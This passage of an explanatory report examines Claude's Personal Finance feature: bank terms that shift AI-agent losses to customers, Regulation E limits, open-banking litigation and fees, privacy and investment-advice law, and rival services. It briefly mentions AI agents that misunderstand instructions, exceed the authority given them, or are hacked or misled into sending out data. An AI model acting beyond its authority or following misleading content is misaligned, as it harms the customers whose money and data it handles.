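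*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the bank's new Section 15, under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't promise to check these transactions, even if somebody has manipulated the information the agent relied on. Its definition of an agent includes even software that takes "non-autonomous" action, so Claude could well meet it when reading an account through Plaid. But Claude can't submit a payment through Personal Finance, so the terms on transactions wouldn't apply. The terms on blocking tools and withdrawing access could still affect the user.

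Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), if a customer gives someone authority over an account, that person's transactions generally count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend".

Chase is stricter about agents. Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. The AI notices in Chase's website terms make customers responsible if an agent misunderstands an instruction or "exceeds the authority you gave it". According to Era, Chase's updated account agreement makes customers responsible for improper use of a login. Era has an interest in that point, since it sells a way to connect an assistant without sharing the password.

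JPMorgan Chase defines an agent as software that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action on someone's behalf. This fits a program that logs in and pays bills much better than it fits Claude reading records that Plaid has collected. The wording leaves some room for argument, but the clause about an agent's errors seems largely irrelevant to a read-only link.

Citi, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, and Citi's November update holds customers responsible for an outside agent's actions even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

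### Who pays for an unauthorised transfer?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it, limit how much a customer can lose when someone takes money electronically from their bank account without permission. The limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem to the bank.

| What happened | When the customer reports it | The most they can lose |
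|---|---|---|
| Someone stole a debit card, bank login or other means of access | Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| The same | After two business days | $500 |
| An unauthorised transfer appeared on a statement | More than 60 days after the bank sent the statement | No limit for transfers made after the 60 days and before the report, in addition to any loss above |
| Someone used only the account number | Within 60 days of the bank sending the statement | $0 |

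Suppose a customer finds out on Monday that someone has stolen their bank login. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $700 on Thursday. A customer who calls the bank on Wednesday, in time for it to block the second transfer, loses at most $50, but one who waits until Friday could lose $500.

Missing the 60-day deadline can cost much more. For example, if a bank statement sent on 1 March shows a thief's $20 test payment, the customer doesn't report it, and the thief takes $5,000 on 10 May, the customer could lose the whole $5,000. The bank can charge the customer for the later transfer only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

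Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer's carelessness doesn't raise the liability limits, even if they write their PIN on their debit card. Banks also can't use a contract to remove rights that the Act gives consumers. Wells Fargo's agent terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", as Faisal notes, so their "AT YOUR OWN RISK" warning doesn't cancel the $50 limit.

After a customer reports a disputed transfer, the bank generally has 10 business days to investigate. If it provisionally returns the money, it can take up to 45 days, or up to 90 for some payments, including debit card purchases in shops. It may hold back $50 of the provisional refund. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer or meets the conditions for bearing part of the loss. If they still disagree, they may have to go to arbitration, which Chase and Wells Fargo require for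 most disputes under their online agreements.

These limits cover only personal accounts, so they don't protect a freelancer who links a business checking account. Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50.

The law counts a transfer as "unauthorised" only if someone other than the customer started it without authority and the customer didn't benefit from it. The caller in the earlier example persuaded the user to send the savings, so Regulation E generally wouldn't require the bank to refund the money. The limits would apply if the caller had instead tricked the user into revealing their password and then made the transfer, or if a thief had made it with a password stolen through a fake linking page.

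Another exception covers people to whom the customer has given a card, password, or other means of access. If a customer lends a relative a debit card to withdraw $50 and the relative withdraws $500, the customer generally bears the whole loss. The customer also remains liable for later withdrawals until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Banks can use this exception to argue that customers must pay for an AI agent's mistakes.

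### Linking through Plaid compared with sharing a password

A customer who signs in at their bank and approves read-only access through Plaid hasn't given anyone the ability to transfer money. If a thief later takes money from the account, the customer should still have the normal protection. The table compares this customer with one who gives an AI agent their bank password.

| Event | Customer who linked through Plaid | Customer who gave an agent their password |
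|---|---|---|
| The AI misunderstands a request about a bill | It can't pay anyone through the link | It may pay the wrong company, and the customer may bear the whole loss |
| A criminal breaks into the AI account | They can read the data but need another way to take money | They may be able to make transfers. The bank may blame the customer, who has a good argument that the limits still apply |
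| A criminal steals the customer's debit card | The usual limits apply | The usual limits apply |

Who bears a loss is less certain for customers whose banks still use the older connection method, because they type their password into Plaid's window. A bank could argue that these customers gave Plaid the means to make a transfer. But they gave Plaid the password so that it could read their data, and they would have no connection to a criminal who stole it from Plaid.

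The law is also less clear about agents than about relatives. Regulation E refers to a "person" who receives a means of access, which covers a company but doesn't obviously cover a program. A bank would probably argue that the customer gave the password to the company running the agent. A customer who had asked the agent only to check a balance could reply that they never authorized anyone to make payments. That is a reasonable argument, but making it could take months, and the customer might be without the money in the meantime.

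### Precautions

Most of these precautions take a few minutes.

- Start a new link or renew an old one from inside Claude, never from a link in an email or text message. This avoids most fake pages. If a password manager doesn't offer to fill in the bank password, check the web address before typing it.
- Turn on two-step verification for the email or Google account used to sign in to Claude, and sign out of Claude on shared computers. Anyone who gets into Claude can ask about the linked accounts.
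- Don't give an AI agent a bank password or one-time code. The agent may get the power to make payments, and the bank may hold the customer responsible for them.
- Link only the accounts needed for the questions. A thief can't learn about a medical payment from Claude if the card used for it isn't linked.
- Turn off email, browser and other tools before asking about linked accounts. If something misleads Claude, it will have fewer ways to send out data or make changes.
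- Turn on payment alerts in the bank's own app and read every statement. Claude's data can be a day or two old, and a late report can turn a $50 loss into a much larger one.
- If a caller claims to be from the bank, hang up and call the number on the back of the card, even if they know about recent purchases. The bank may not refund money that the customer sends to a criminal.
- Anyone who has already given an agent their password should change it and tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission. Until the bank knows, it may treat the agent's payments as authorised. Wells Fargo expects customers to keep evidence that they withdrew access.
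- Cancel unused links at the bank as well as in Claude. Wells Fargo requires customers to tell it when they stop using a service. Bank of America ends permission automatically, but only 365 days after the customer last gave it or after 180 days without any access.
- After a notice of a data breach, go directly to the company's website to change the password, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advises. The notice itself could be fake. If the company or its data aggregator had the bank password, change that too.

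## Which US rules apply?

A customer can ask a bank to share account data with Claude, but no enforceable federal rule currently requires the bank to agree. Congress gave people a right to their own account data in 2010, and a court has since blocked the rule that would have extended that right to apps. Personal Finance therefore depends on banks' willingness to share data, usually under contracts with Plaid.

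Once the data leaves the bank, federal privacy and security rules almost certainly apply to Plaid and arguably apply to Anthropic. Investment-advice law doesn't cover a question about grocery spending, but it comes much closer to applying when a subscriber asks Claude to pick a fund.

### Can a customer make the bank share?

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires a bank to "make available to a consumer, upon request" the information it holds about that person's accounts. This plainly covers customers who request their own transactions. It may also cover a company the customer has chosen to receive them, depending on how "consumer" is interpreted. The Act defines the term to include an "agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual".

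The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under Section 1033, took the broad view. In October 2024 it issued a rule requiring banks to share data with companies that customers authorise, according to the CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) sets out the main terms:

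- The rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other financial companies.
- They had to provide 24 months of transactions, along with the account's terms and conditions.
- They couldn't charge the customer or the app for the data.
- The app could use the data only as far as "reasonably necessary" for the product the customer had asked for, and could collect it for only a year at a time.
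- The largest banks had to comply first, in 2026, and the smallest ones covered had until 2030.

Claude already gets about the same length of history. But the rule would also have required banks to supply a credit card's interest rate if Anthropic asked for it, and Claude doesn't currently receive that.

Forcht Bank, which operates in Kentucky, and two banking trade groups sued the CFPB on the day it finished the rule. Under new leadership in 2025, the CFPB told the court that its own rule was unlawful. That left the Financial Technology Association, a trade group for companies that build financial apps, to defend the rule. In July the CFPB changed course and asked the court to pause the case while it wrote a replacement. In August, in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), it invited comments on who counts as a representative, who should pay, and the risks to security and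 privacy.

The Eastern District of Kentucky court blocked the 2024 rule on 29 October 2025. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge reasoned that "representative" should mean something similar to an agent or trustee, who both owe loyalty to the person they act for. Under that reading, an app company with an ordinary commercial contract wouldn't qualify. The judge also thought the CFPB had probably failed to consider how several of the rule's provisions could together weaken security, and saw merit in the complaint that banks faced deadlines before the industry standards they needed were ready.

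This was a preliminary order, so the judge decided only that the banks were likely to win. On the main point, the Financial Technology Association had a decent reply, which was that Section 1033 also directs the CFPB to promote standard, machine-readable formats. People rarely read such files themselves, so that instruction makes more sense if Congress expected customers to pass the data to someone else's software. The judge's reasoning also leaves room for apps that accept a duty of loyalty to their users, as registered investment advisers do.

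### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The 2024 rule has not been repealed, but the CFPB can't enforce it until the agency finishes reconsidering it. The court had already moved the first deadline from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and banks didn't have to comply by either date. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026), a law firm's note to banks, still advised them to keep preparing, because customers' control over their data could come up in private lawsuits and state investigations.

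The CFPB has been slow to replace the rule. It first planned an interim rule, which would have taken effect sooner, but switched to the full process with public comment after receiving another $145 million in funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). In early August, the CFPB sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews major regulations. *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), a post on Consumer Finance Monitor by the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggested that the review might take only weeks.

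It took longer, and in October the proposal was still under review, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*, a guide from a company that sells data-sharing software to banks. The normal 90 days ran out in early November, and there is no sign that the CFPB has published the proposal since. Even if it had come out in November, it could hardly have become a final rule by now, because the public typically gets 60 days to comment.

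The courts are unlikely to settle the matter before the CFPB finishes its new rule. The CFPB and the Financial Technology Association both appealed the October 2025 order, but in March 2026 the appeals court put their cases on hold until then.

In the meantime, a bank that refuses to connect with Plaid does not break any federal rule that the CFPB can enforce. Most large banks share data anyway, because their customers expect it. At least 100 million Americans had authorised some company to access their financial data by 2024, before any deadline applied. But if a bank cut off Claude's access, a customer's realistic options would be to complain, change banks or paste a bank statement into Claude.

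New York could create its own right. Two matching bills from March 2026 would require financial institutions to build an interface for outside companies' requests, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). Bloom Credit says the bills would also ban fees, cover small-business accounts and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would apply to banks elsewhere that serve New Yorkers. Both bills were still in committee in October.

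### Who pays for the connection?

In 2025 JPMorgan Chase reportedly told data aggregators that it would start charging for access to customers' data, with the highest prices for companies that use the data for payments. That September, the bank and Plaid announced an agreement that included "a pricing structure". They didn't publish the prices, but said the deal wouldn't affect Plaid's existing customer agreements. Anthropic launched Personal Finance more than a year later, so that assurance may not cover it.

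Banks argue that they pay to build and secure these connections and should be able to recover the cost. The court order cites a CFPB estimate that complying with the 2024 rule would cost banks up to $47 million a year. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, points out that Section 1033 doesn't mention fees and that Congress bans fees explicitly when it wants to. It adds that free access lets aggregators charge for what banks give them free, and gives apps no reason to request less data, according to Orrick's *The CFPB's PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025).

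JPMorgan made a related complaint about the number of requests. It said many came from permission a customer had given once, when opening an account with an app, and not from the customer asking for anything at the time. Personal Finance probably produces many such requests, since Plaid checks for new transactions daily whether or not the user opens Claude.

The payments company Stripe argued in August 2025 that JPMorgan's proposed fees would break both the statute and the 2024 rule, which was then still in effect (PYMNTS's *Data Privacy and Access Emerge as Flashpoints in Open Banking Debate*). On this view, a right to data "upon request" includes free access. FDATA, a trade group that supports data sharing, argued in its comments to the CFPB that banks already recover the cost of providing data through account fees, lending and card payments, and that new charges would turn a legal right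 into "a paid privilege".

The strongest reason to worry about fees is that banks compete with many of the apps that would have to pay them. The Congressional Research Service notes that JPMorgan earns more when customers pay by card than when they pay straight from a bank account, so it might charge payment apps high prices to discourage that competition. Cost recovery would justify charging roughly what a request costs the bank, but wouldn't by itself justify charging one type of app more than another for the same data. The court summarised both sides' arguments on fees but made no separate finding about them.

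One credit union told the CFPB that each request costs a bank between 5 and 25 cents, according to PYMNTS's *14,000 Open Banking Rule Comments Show Deep Divides Over Privacy*. If banks charged those amounts, and each check by Plaid counted as one request, a single linked bank would cost this much over 30 days:

| How often Plaid checks | At 5 cents a request | At 25 cents a request |
|---|---|---|
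| Once a day | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Four times a day | $6.00 | $30.00 |

The top figure is more than the full $20 that a Pro subscriber pays Anthropic. Real prices could be far lower, especially at large banks that spread the cost of their systems over more requests. But even a modest fee per request would give Plaid and Anthropic a reason to check accounts less often, and the balances Claude sees would then be further out of date.

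The CFPB has considered a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of requests free and charge for the rest, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). If the first 30 requests a month were free and the rest cost 5 cents each, four checks a day would cost $4.50 a month instead of $6. Whether the change would noticeably affect budgeting apps depends on the actual allowance and price. Whatever the CFPB chooses, either the banks or the app companies will probably sue, as experts predicted in Berry (2026), *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*.

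### Privacy and security duties

The main federal law on financial privacy is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It generally stops a bank from giving a customer's private information to an unrelated company without telling the customer and offering a way to opt out. These requirements don't apply when the customer consents to the sharing or asks for it, which is how a bank can lawfully send two years of transactions to Plaid.

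The Act also requires financial institutions to keep customer information secure. For companies that aren't banks, the details are mostly in the Safeguards Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces. Among other things, a company under the rule has to:

- put a qualified person in charge of information security and assess the risks in writing
- encrypt customer information and test its defences
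- require more than a password from anyone who logs in to systems holding the information
- check that its suppliers protect the information too
- dispose of the information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legal or legitimate business reason to keep it
- tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach that exposes the unencrypted information of at least 500 people

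The disposal requirement may be the most useful one for a user who has left Personal Finance, because it would limit how long a company can keep old transactions without a good reason. But customers can't sue over violations of the Act, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

Under these rules, a "financial institution" is any company significantly engaged in financial activities, including processing financial data and giving financial advice, so the term covers mortgage brokers and tax preparers as well as banks. When the FTC issued its first privacy rule under the Act in 2000, it also took the view that a website gathering a person's accounts in one place was a financial institution. Plaid's whole business is moving financial data, so it very likely meets the definition.

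The better argument is that the Safeguards Rule covers Personal Finance, but neither the FTC nor a court appears to have decided whether a general AI assistant becomes a financial institution when it adds a feature like this. Anthropic could argue that it is an AI company and that questions about household bills are a tiny part of what it does. But the FTC's own examples of financial institutions include a shop that issues its own credit card, even though most of its business is selling goods. A shop that merely lets a customer run a tab is not covered. Personal Finance is much more like the credit card, because it is a standing service that collects account data every day. The FTC's description of an account-gathering website from 2000 also fits the Personal Finance hub fairly well.

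The 2024 CFPB rule would have made the argument largely unnecessary, because it required any company receiving data under the rule, whatever its type, to meet Gramm-Leach-Bliley security standards. It would also have turned some promises that companies now make voluntarily into legal duties. For instance, Plaid might have had to show that using people's data to develop AI was reasonably necessary for the service they wanted.

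Users can also lose some state privacy rights when a company counts as a financial institution. About 20 states have their own privacy laws, according to an industry letter that PYMNTS quoted in 2025. Many of these laws exempt financial data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already covers. California's exemption applies only to the information, not to the whole company. If Anthropic comes under the federal Act, a Californian might keep the state right to have ordinary chats deleted but lose it for the linked bank records.

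The Federal Trade Commission Act applies to Anthropic whether or not it is a financial institution. The Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and breaking a clear privacy promise can count as deception. If Anthropic trained a model on hub conversations after promising not to, the FTC could take action.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection inquiry that began in summer 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). No report appears to link the inquiry to bank accounts or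 financial features, and the inquiry began months before Anthropic launched Personal Finance. The request for privacy policies could eventually lead the FTC to examine the hub's data terms, but this is speculation.

### When does an answer become investment advice?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others, for pay, on what securities are worth or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and funds. Advisers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. They also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest.

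When Claude answers "What did I spend on food?", it is clearly not giving investment advice, because the answer is a sum of past payments and has nothing to do with securities. This is true even if Claude gets the total badly wrong.

A user who asks "Can I afford a trip?" is seeking advice about a holiday. Claude can answer by comparing the price with the user's savings and upcoming bills, without discussing any investment. But if Claude suggested selling $2,000 of an index fund to pay for the flights, it would be giving advice to sell a security. This could happen even if the user never mentioned investing, because Claude can see the balance of a linked brokerage account.

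"Which fund should I buy?" is the difficult question. If Claude names a fund, it is recommending a security. The user also pays Anthropic, and under 1987 guidance from the SEC's staff, a fee for a wider service that includes investment advice can count as payment for that advice.

The remaining question is whether Anthropic is in the business of giving such advice. The SEC's staff can consider a company to be in that business if it presents itself as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely. Anthropic doesn't appear to do the first two. But if thousands of subscribers ask about funds and Claude regularly names one, it would be hard to call the recommendations rare.

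Claude could give specific advice without naming a fund. Explaining how index funds work and why their fees matter is education, and a general suggestion to divide money between securities, insurance and property isn't specific advice under the 1987 guidance. But telling a user to put 70% of their savings into growth-stock funds is specific. The AI models that Choukhmane and colleagues tested often recommended diversified share funds, and answers like that could be regulated more easily than users would expect.

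Anthropic would have two reasonable defences. The first is that the Act exempts publishers of genuine financial publications, which in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. That might cover a general explanation of funds, but it would help much less with an answer based on one person's bank balance. Anthropic could also argue that Claude is a tool, like a spreadsheet, and that the user does the analysis. But the SEC already expects robo-advisers, programs that choose a portfolio from a customer's answers to a questionnaire, to register, so using software instead of a person clearly doesn't put advice outside the Act. It appears to be undecided whether a general assistant that sometimes discusses funds should get the same treatment.

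### What a disclaimer can do

Anthropic's statement that Personal Finance isn't designed to give investment advice has some legal value, because it shows that the company doesn't present itself as an adviser and makes it harder for users to claim they were promised an adviser. It also gives users a useful warning.

But the Act's test is about what a company does. If Claude told a subscriber to move their savings into a named fund, that would still be investment advice, even with a disclaimer elsewhere in the product. The Act also voids any contract term in which a client gives up its protections, so if Anthropic did count as an adviser, it couldn't avoid the duties by having users agree that it wasn't one. Limiting what Claude can see or do is a stronger precaution than a disclaimer, and Anthropic has done this by leaving out investment holdings. Anthropic also plans to work with licensed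 professionals and regulated firms, which could let it offer investment advice through someone who already has the necessary registration.

Even if a court decided that Anthropic had acted as an unregistered adviser, a user might recover very little. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Act to cancel an advisory contract and get back what they paid, but not to recover investment losses. Someone who lost $5,000 on a fund Claude recommended might therefore get back some of their $20-a-month subscription. They would need another legal claim, such as fraud or negligence under state law, to seek the $5,000.

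## How does it compare with rival services, and who gains from it?

ChatGPT's version of this feature covers more of a person's finances than Claude's does, and OpenAI now lets people use it without paying. Claude has the stricter privacy rule, because Anthropic promises not to train its models on conversations in the hub, regardless of the user's other settings. No published test appears to compare how accurately the two handle bank records.

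### Five services compared

Perplexity, an AI search service, began linking bank accounts, credit cards and loans through Plaid in April, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights*. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, as Keverenge mentions. Era's connector works inside Claude and other assistants. The companies change these products often, so each column of the table has its own date. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

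| | Claude Personal Finance | ChatGPT Finances | Perplexity | Gemini with Wallet | Era connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2026 | Late 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Price and eligibility | From $17 a month, US only | Free and paid plans, US only | Any signed-in user in the US or Canada; advanced analysis on paid plans | — | Works with all individual Claude plans; Era also sells its own plans |
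| Account types | Bank and card accounts | Bank, card, loan and investment accounts | Bank, card, loan and brokerage accounts | Spending through Google Wallet | Bank accounts |
| Investment holdings | No | Yes, if the institution shares them | Yes | — | Advertises help with portfolios |
| Credit data | Card limits | Experian credit report and score | Card and loan balances and interest rates | — | — |
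| Memory | Leaves out chats that use linked accounts | Saves financial memories | — | — | Shares saved facts between assistants |
| Model training | No, for chats in the hub | Follows the user's general setting | — | — | The hub's promise doesn't automatically apply |
| Ability to act | None | None | None | — | Can set rules on paid plans; transfers in a small test |

Wider access helps, for example, when a user is deciding which debt to pay down first. If someone owes $3,000 on a card that charges 29% a year and $3,000 on another that charges 18%, putting a spare $1,000 towards the first saves about $110 more in interest over a year than putting it towards the second. Claude doesn't receive interest rates, so the user has to type them in. ChatGPT can read them if the bank supplies them, though OpenAI warns that some banks don't. Perplexity should be able to as well, since a sample question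 for it in Plaid (2026) asks for a debt payoff plan based on interest rates and minimum payments.

Perplexity says that account data stays off its servers. This presumably means that it doesn't store the bank's records, not that its software never handles the data, since the software needs a balance to answer a question about one. An answer such as "you owe $8,000" could still end up in the chat history.

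If Gemini has access only to payments made through Google Wallet, it could miss a large part of some households' spending, such as rent paid from a checking account.

Era's connector can do the most, and users should check what it can do before installing it. Anthropic's *Era Context*, the connector's listing in Claude's directory, names tools for forecasting spending, managing automation rules and asking the user to confirm or reject an inference about them. Another tool, called "upgrade", is grouped with Era's billing plans, so Claude could presumably help a user buy a better Era plan during a chat. Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that the tools will work as intended.

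The same listing recommends Versine, a connector for sending money to friends from inside Claude. Users must approve every payment in Versine's own app. So people can already make payments through Claude, but not through Personal Finance. Similarly, Finances in ChatGPT can't trade shares, but some separate plugins can.

### How ChatGPT's version grew

OpenAI prepared for its feature partly by hiring Ethan Bloch, who had run the AI personal finance startup Hiro Finance, and his team, according to American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*. OpenAI released a preview on 15 May 2026 to US subscribers on Pro, its most expensive plan.

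Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, told American Banker that OpenAI might have started with Pro subscribers to sell that plan, to limit the number of early users, or to recover what it paid for the data. OpenAI extended the feature to Plus subscribers in June and later to users on its cheaper Go plan and its free plan. The free release weakens the argument that linked accounts are too expensive to give away, although OpenAI may be accepting a loss on free users in the hope that some will subscribe.

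OpenAI has also added data that Plaid doesn't supply. Users can connect their credit report from Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, even without linking a bank. They see a VantageScore 3.0, a credit score between 300 and 850, along with the accounts, payment history and inquiries behind it, and can get alerts when a new account or inquiry appears. Checking the score this way doesn't lower it.

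A credit report can include debts that the user never linked, such as an old store card, but Experian updates it only monthly and shows the balance that each lender last reported. Someone who clears a $2,000 card debt on 3 December might still see it on the report at Christmas, long after the linked card shows zero. Some lenders also use other scores, so a mortgage applicant's bank may have a different number.

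The other large addition is Tax Checkup, which estimates how much a user will owe or get back for the 2026 tax year but doesn't file a return. It compares the expected tax with what the user has already paid and suggests deductions to look into. It starts with federal income tax and may include state tax. People can use it without linking a bank by typing in their income or uploading a pay stub.

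During a checkup, ChatGPT is meant to remove Social Security numbers from uploaded documents before the model processes them. It doesn't do this for files from other chats, so it's safer to start the checkup before uploading anything. The estimate is also worth checking, because AI models did badly on complicated tax questions in Saturn's test. Newer models may well do better, but a wrong estimate in December can still lead to an unexpected tax bill in April.

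### Training and memory

ChatGPT applies its general training setting to finance conversations, so for someone who has already turned training off, the two companies' rules are much the same. Claude's rule helps people who allow training on their other chats or have never looked at the setting. A programmer might be happy for Anthropic to learn from their code but not from their medical bills, which Claude's rule allows. In ChatGPT, they would have to opt out of everything or keep changing the setting.

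Anthropic chose not to train models on hub conversations, and it bears most of the disadvantage itself. When a user points out that Claude has counted a card payment twice, Anthropic can't train a model on that conversation, although it could use invented accounts to teach the same lesson. If this makes Claude improve more slowly at household finance, users will eventually get somewhat worse answers in exchange for their privacy. There is no public evidence yet of such a slowdown.

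Choosing between the services on memory is harder. ChatGPT can save what OpenAI calls financial memories, such as a savings goal, a loan from the user's parents, or a partner who pays half the rent, and use them in later finance conversations anywhere in ChatGPT. Users then don't have to repeat explanations, as they might with Claude.

But saved facts go out of date. Suppose ChatGPT has saved that a user's partner pays half of the $1,800 rent, and the partner moves out. If the user forgets to correct this, ChatGPT could plan a budget that still includes the partner's $900 a month. Claude is less likely to make this mistake because it starts without the old assumption.

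Financial memories also make leaving ChatGPT more work. Disconnecting a bank doesn't delete the memories or past conversations, so a user has to delete those separately. The account data is easier to remove. OpenAI has a 30-day deadline for deleting it, and says Plaid deletes the data tied to the ChatGPT connection within the same period, subject to Plaid's policies.

ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or create memories, but they can't access linked accounts. Someone who wanted to ask how much they had spent on gambling without saving the chat to their history would have to paste in the payments by hand.

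### What Anthropic and OpenAI gain

Anthropic makes money from Personal Finance only if the feature persuades people to subscribe or stops them from cancelling. Someone who moves from the free plan to Pro brings in $240 a year at the monthly price. An existing Pro subscriber who links a bank brings in nothing extra, while Anthropic has to pay for the computing and presumably for Plaid. Suppose the feature keeps one in 50 of these subscribers from cancelling for a year. That is worth $4.80 per subscriber, so the feature would lose money on them if it cost more than that to run.

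Charging for subscriptions fits Anthropic's promise of no advertising, but it gives the company a reason to want people to rely on Claude every day, even when they have no need to ask about their money. Ehsan describes this as the attraction for investors, because daily use by households would help justify the enormous sums companies are spending on consumer AI. After Anthropic's planned stock listing, shareholders could also press it to find new income from the feature, which would test the promise on advertising.

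Anthropic is starting well behind OpenAI. PYMNTS reported the day after the launch that Claude's share of consumers using AI for money management had risen from 3% to 4%, against 15% for ChatGPT. Because the feature had only just launched, the increase must have come from people using Claude in other ways, such as pasting in a statement or asking how to pay off a loan.

OpenAI has a different advantage. A person who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their rent, debts and goals would have to start again in Claude, so they have a reason to stay even if Claude's answers are better. Claude's own users give up less by leaving because its memory is short. That's good for them, but it means Anthropic has to keep them with the quality of the product.

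### Plaid's position and its two-thirds figure

Plaid can earn money whichever assistant people choose. It connects accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and also for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September (McGuirk, *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, 2026). In November it added Instinct, another AI assistant, with read-only access (PYMNTS, *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations*, 2026). More than 800 AI companies are building with Plaid, according to a post by Robinson, its technology chief, cited by Ehsan.

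Plaid was growing quickly before ChatGPT and Claude could link bank accounts through it. Its annualised revenue passed $500 million in the last quarter of 2025, and revenue grew by nearly 40% that year, Fortune (2026) reports. The two integrations could add to that growth, but Plaid doesn't publish what Anthropic or OpenAI pays.

Large customers may also be able to bargain with Plaid. Competing aggregators such as Yodlee and MX reach many of the same banks, according to investment research firm Sacra, so OpenAI could threaten to switch. But Plaid also has to cover what JPMorgan now charges it for customers' data.

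The main evidence about who uses these assistants also comes from Plaid. Nearly two-thirds of US users who had linked accounts to AI assistants through Plaid had never used a personal finance app that runs on Plaid. Ehsan reported the figure on 6 November and concluded that assistants appear to be reaching people who skipped budgeting apps. He doesn't say where Plaid published it, how many users it covers or over what period, so it's hard to check how Plaid counted.

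The figure doesn't really support that conclusion. Someone who spent ten years using an app that runs on Yodlee, or their bank's own budgeting tool, would count as never having used a Plaid-powered one. The figure also doesn't show that these people were new to Plaid. Plaid says more than half of Americans with a bank account have used its service, and many of them could have done so through a payment app.

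The two-thirds figure also needs a comparison with adults in general. Suppose 85% of American adults have never used a Plaid-powered finance app (an invented number). If the share is 65% among people who link accounts to AI assistants, then 35% of that group have used one, against 15% of all adults. People who link accounts would then be more likely than adults in general to have used budgeting apps already, which is nearly the opposite of what the two-thirds figure seems to suggest. Without the real number for all adults, nobody can tell which interpretation is right.

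The figure also provides almost no information about Claude. Ehsan published it one day after Anthropic's gradual rollout began, so nearly all the people counted must have linked their accounts to other assistants. It doesn't show whether people kept using the link after the first week or saved any money.

Estimates of how many people use AI for money also vary widely. Plaid's survey found that 55% of US consumers had used it for financial tasks in the previous year, according to EMARKETER's *AI is increasingly part of how consumers manage their finances*. PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* puts the share who had used AI to manage money at nearly one in four. The wording probably explains some of the gap, since Plaid counts solving customer-service problems as a financial task. Plaid also has an obvious interest in the larger number, and neither figure measures how many people have linked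 an account.

### What banks and budgeting apps could lose

When customers check their balance in the bank's app, the bank can also offer them a loan or a savings account. If they ask Claude or ChatGPT instead, they never see the offer. Lerner warned in May that ChatGPT could reduce banks to "underlying financial infrastructure" while customers go elsewhere for advice.

Banks also profit from customers who don't shop around. A customer who keeps $10,000 in a savings account that pays 0.5% earns $50 a year, but could earn $400 at a bank that pays 4%. OpenAI lists moving idle cash into a higher-yield account as something ChatGPT can help with, so the bank could lose that cheap deposit after one good answer. In Plaid's research, 64% of people who had used AI for their finances said it had made them better at evaluating financial products (Robinson). PYMNTS gives another example, in which a customer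 asks AI which credit card to get and months later asks it to help challenge a fee.

Customers still need somewhere to keep their money and pay their bills. JPMorgan Chase's block on outside AI agents stops them from moving money or paying bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), so the bank keeps control of payments for now. There are good security reasons for the policy, but it also brings customers back to the bank's app whenever they want to pay someone. Most customers may not mind, because only about one in five consumers told PYMNTS they would let an autonomous AI agent manage their banking.

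Budgeting apps are more exposed because they have no deposits to fall back on. Someone who pays $100 a year for an app that sorts their spending may well cancel it when ChatGPT does something similar for free. Claude is less of a threat on price, except to apps whose customers already pay for Pro. An app can still compete by doing well what Claude does badly, such as applying the same corrections every month.

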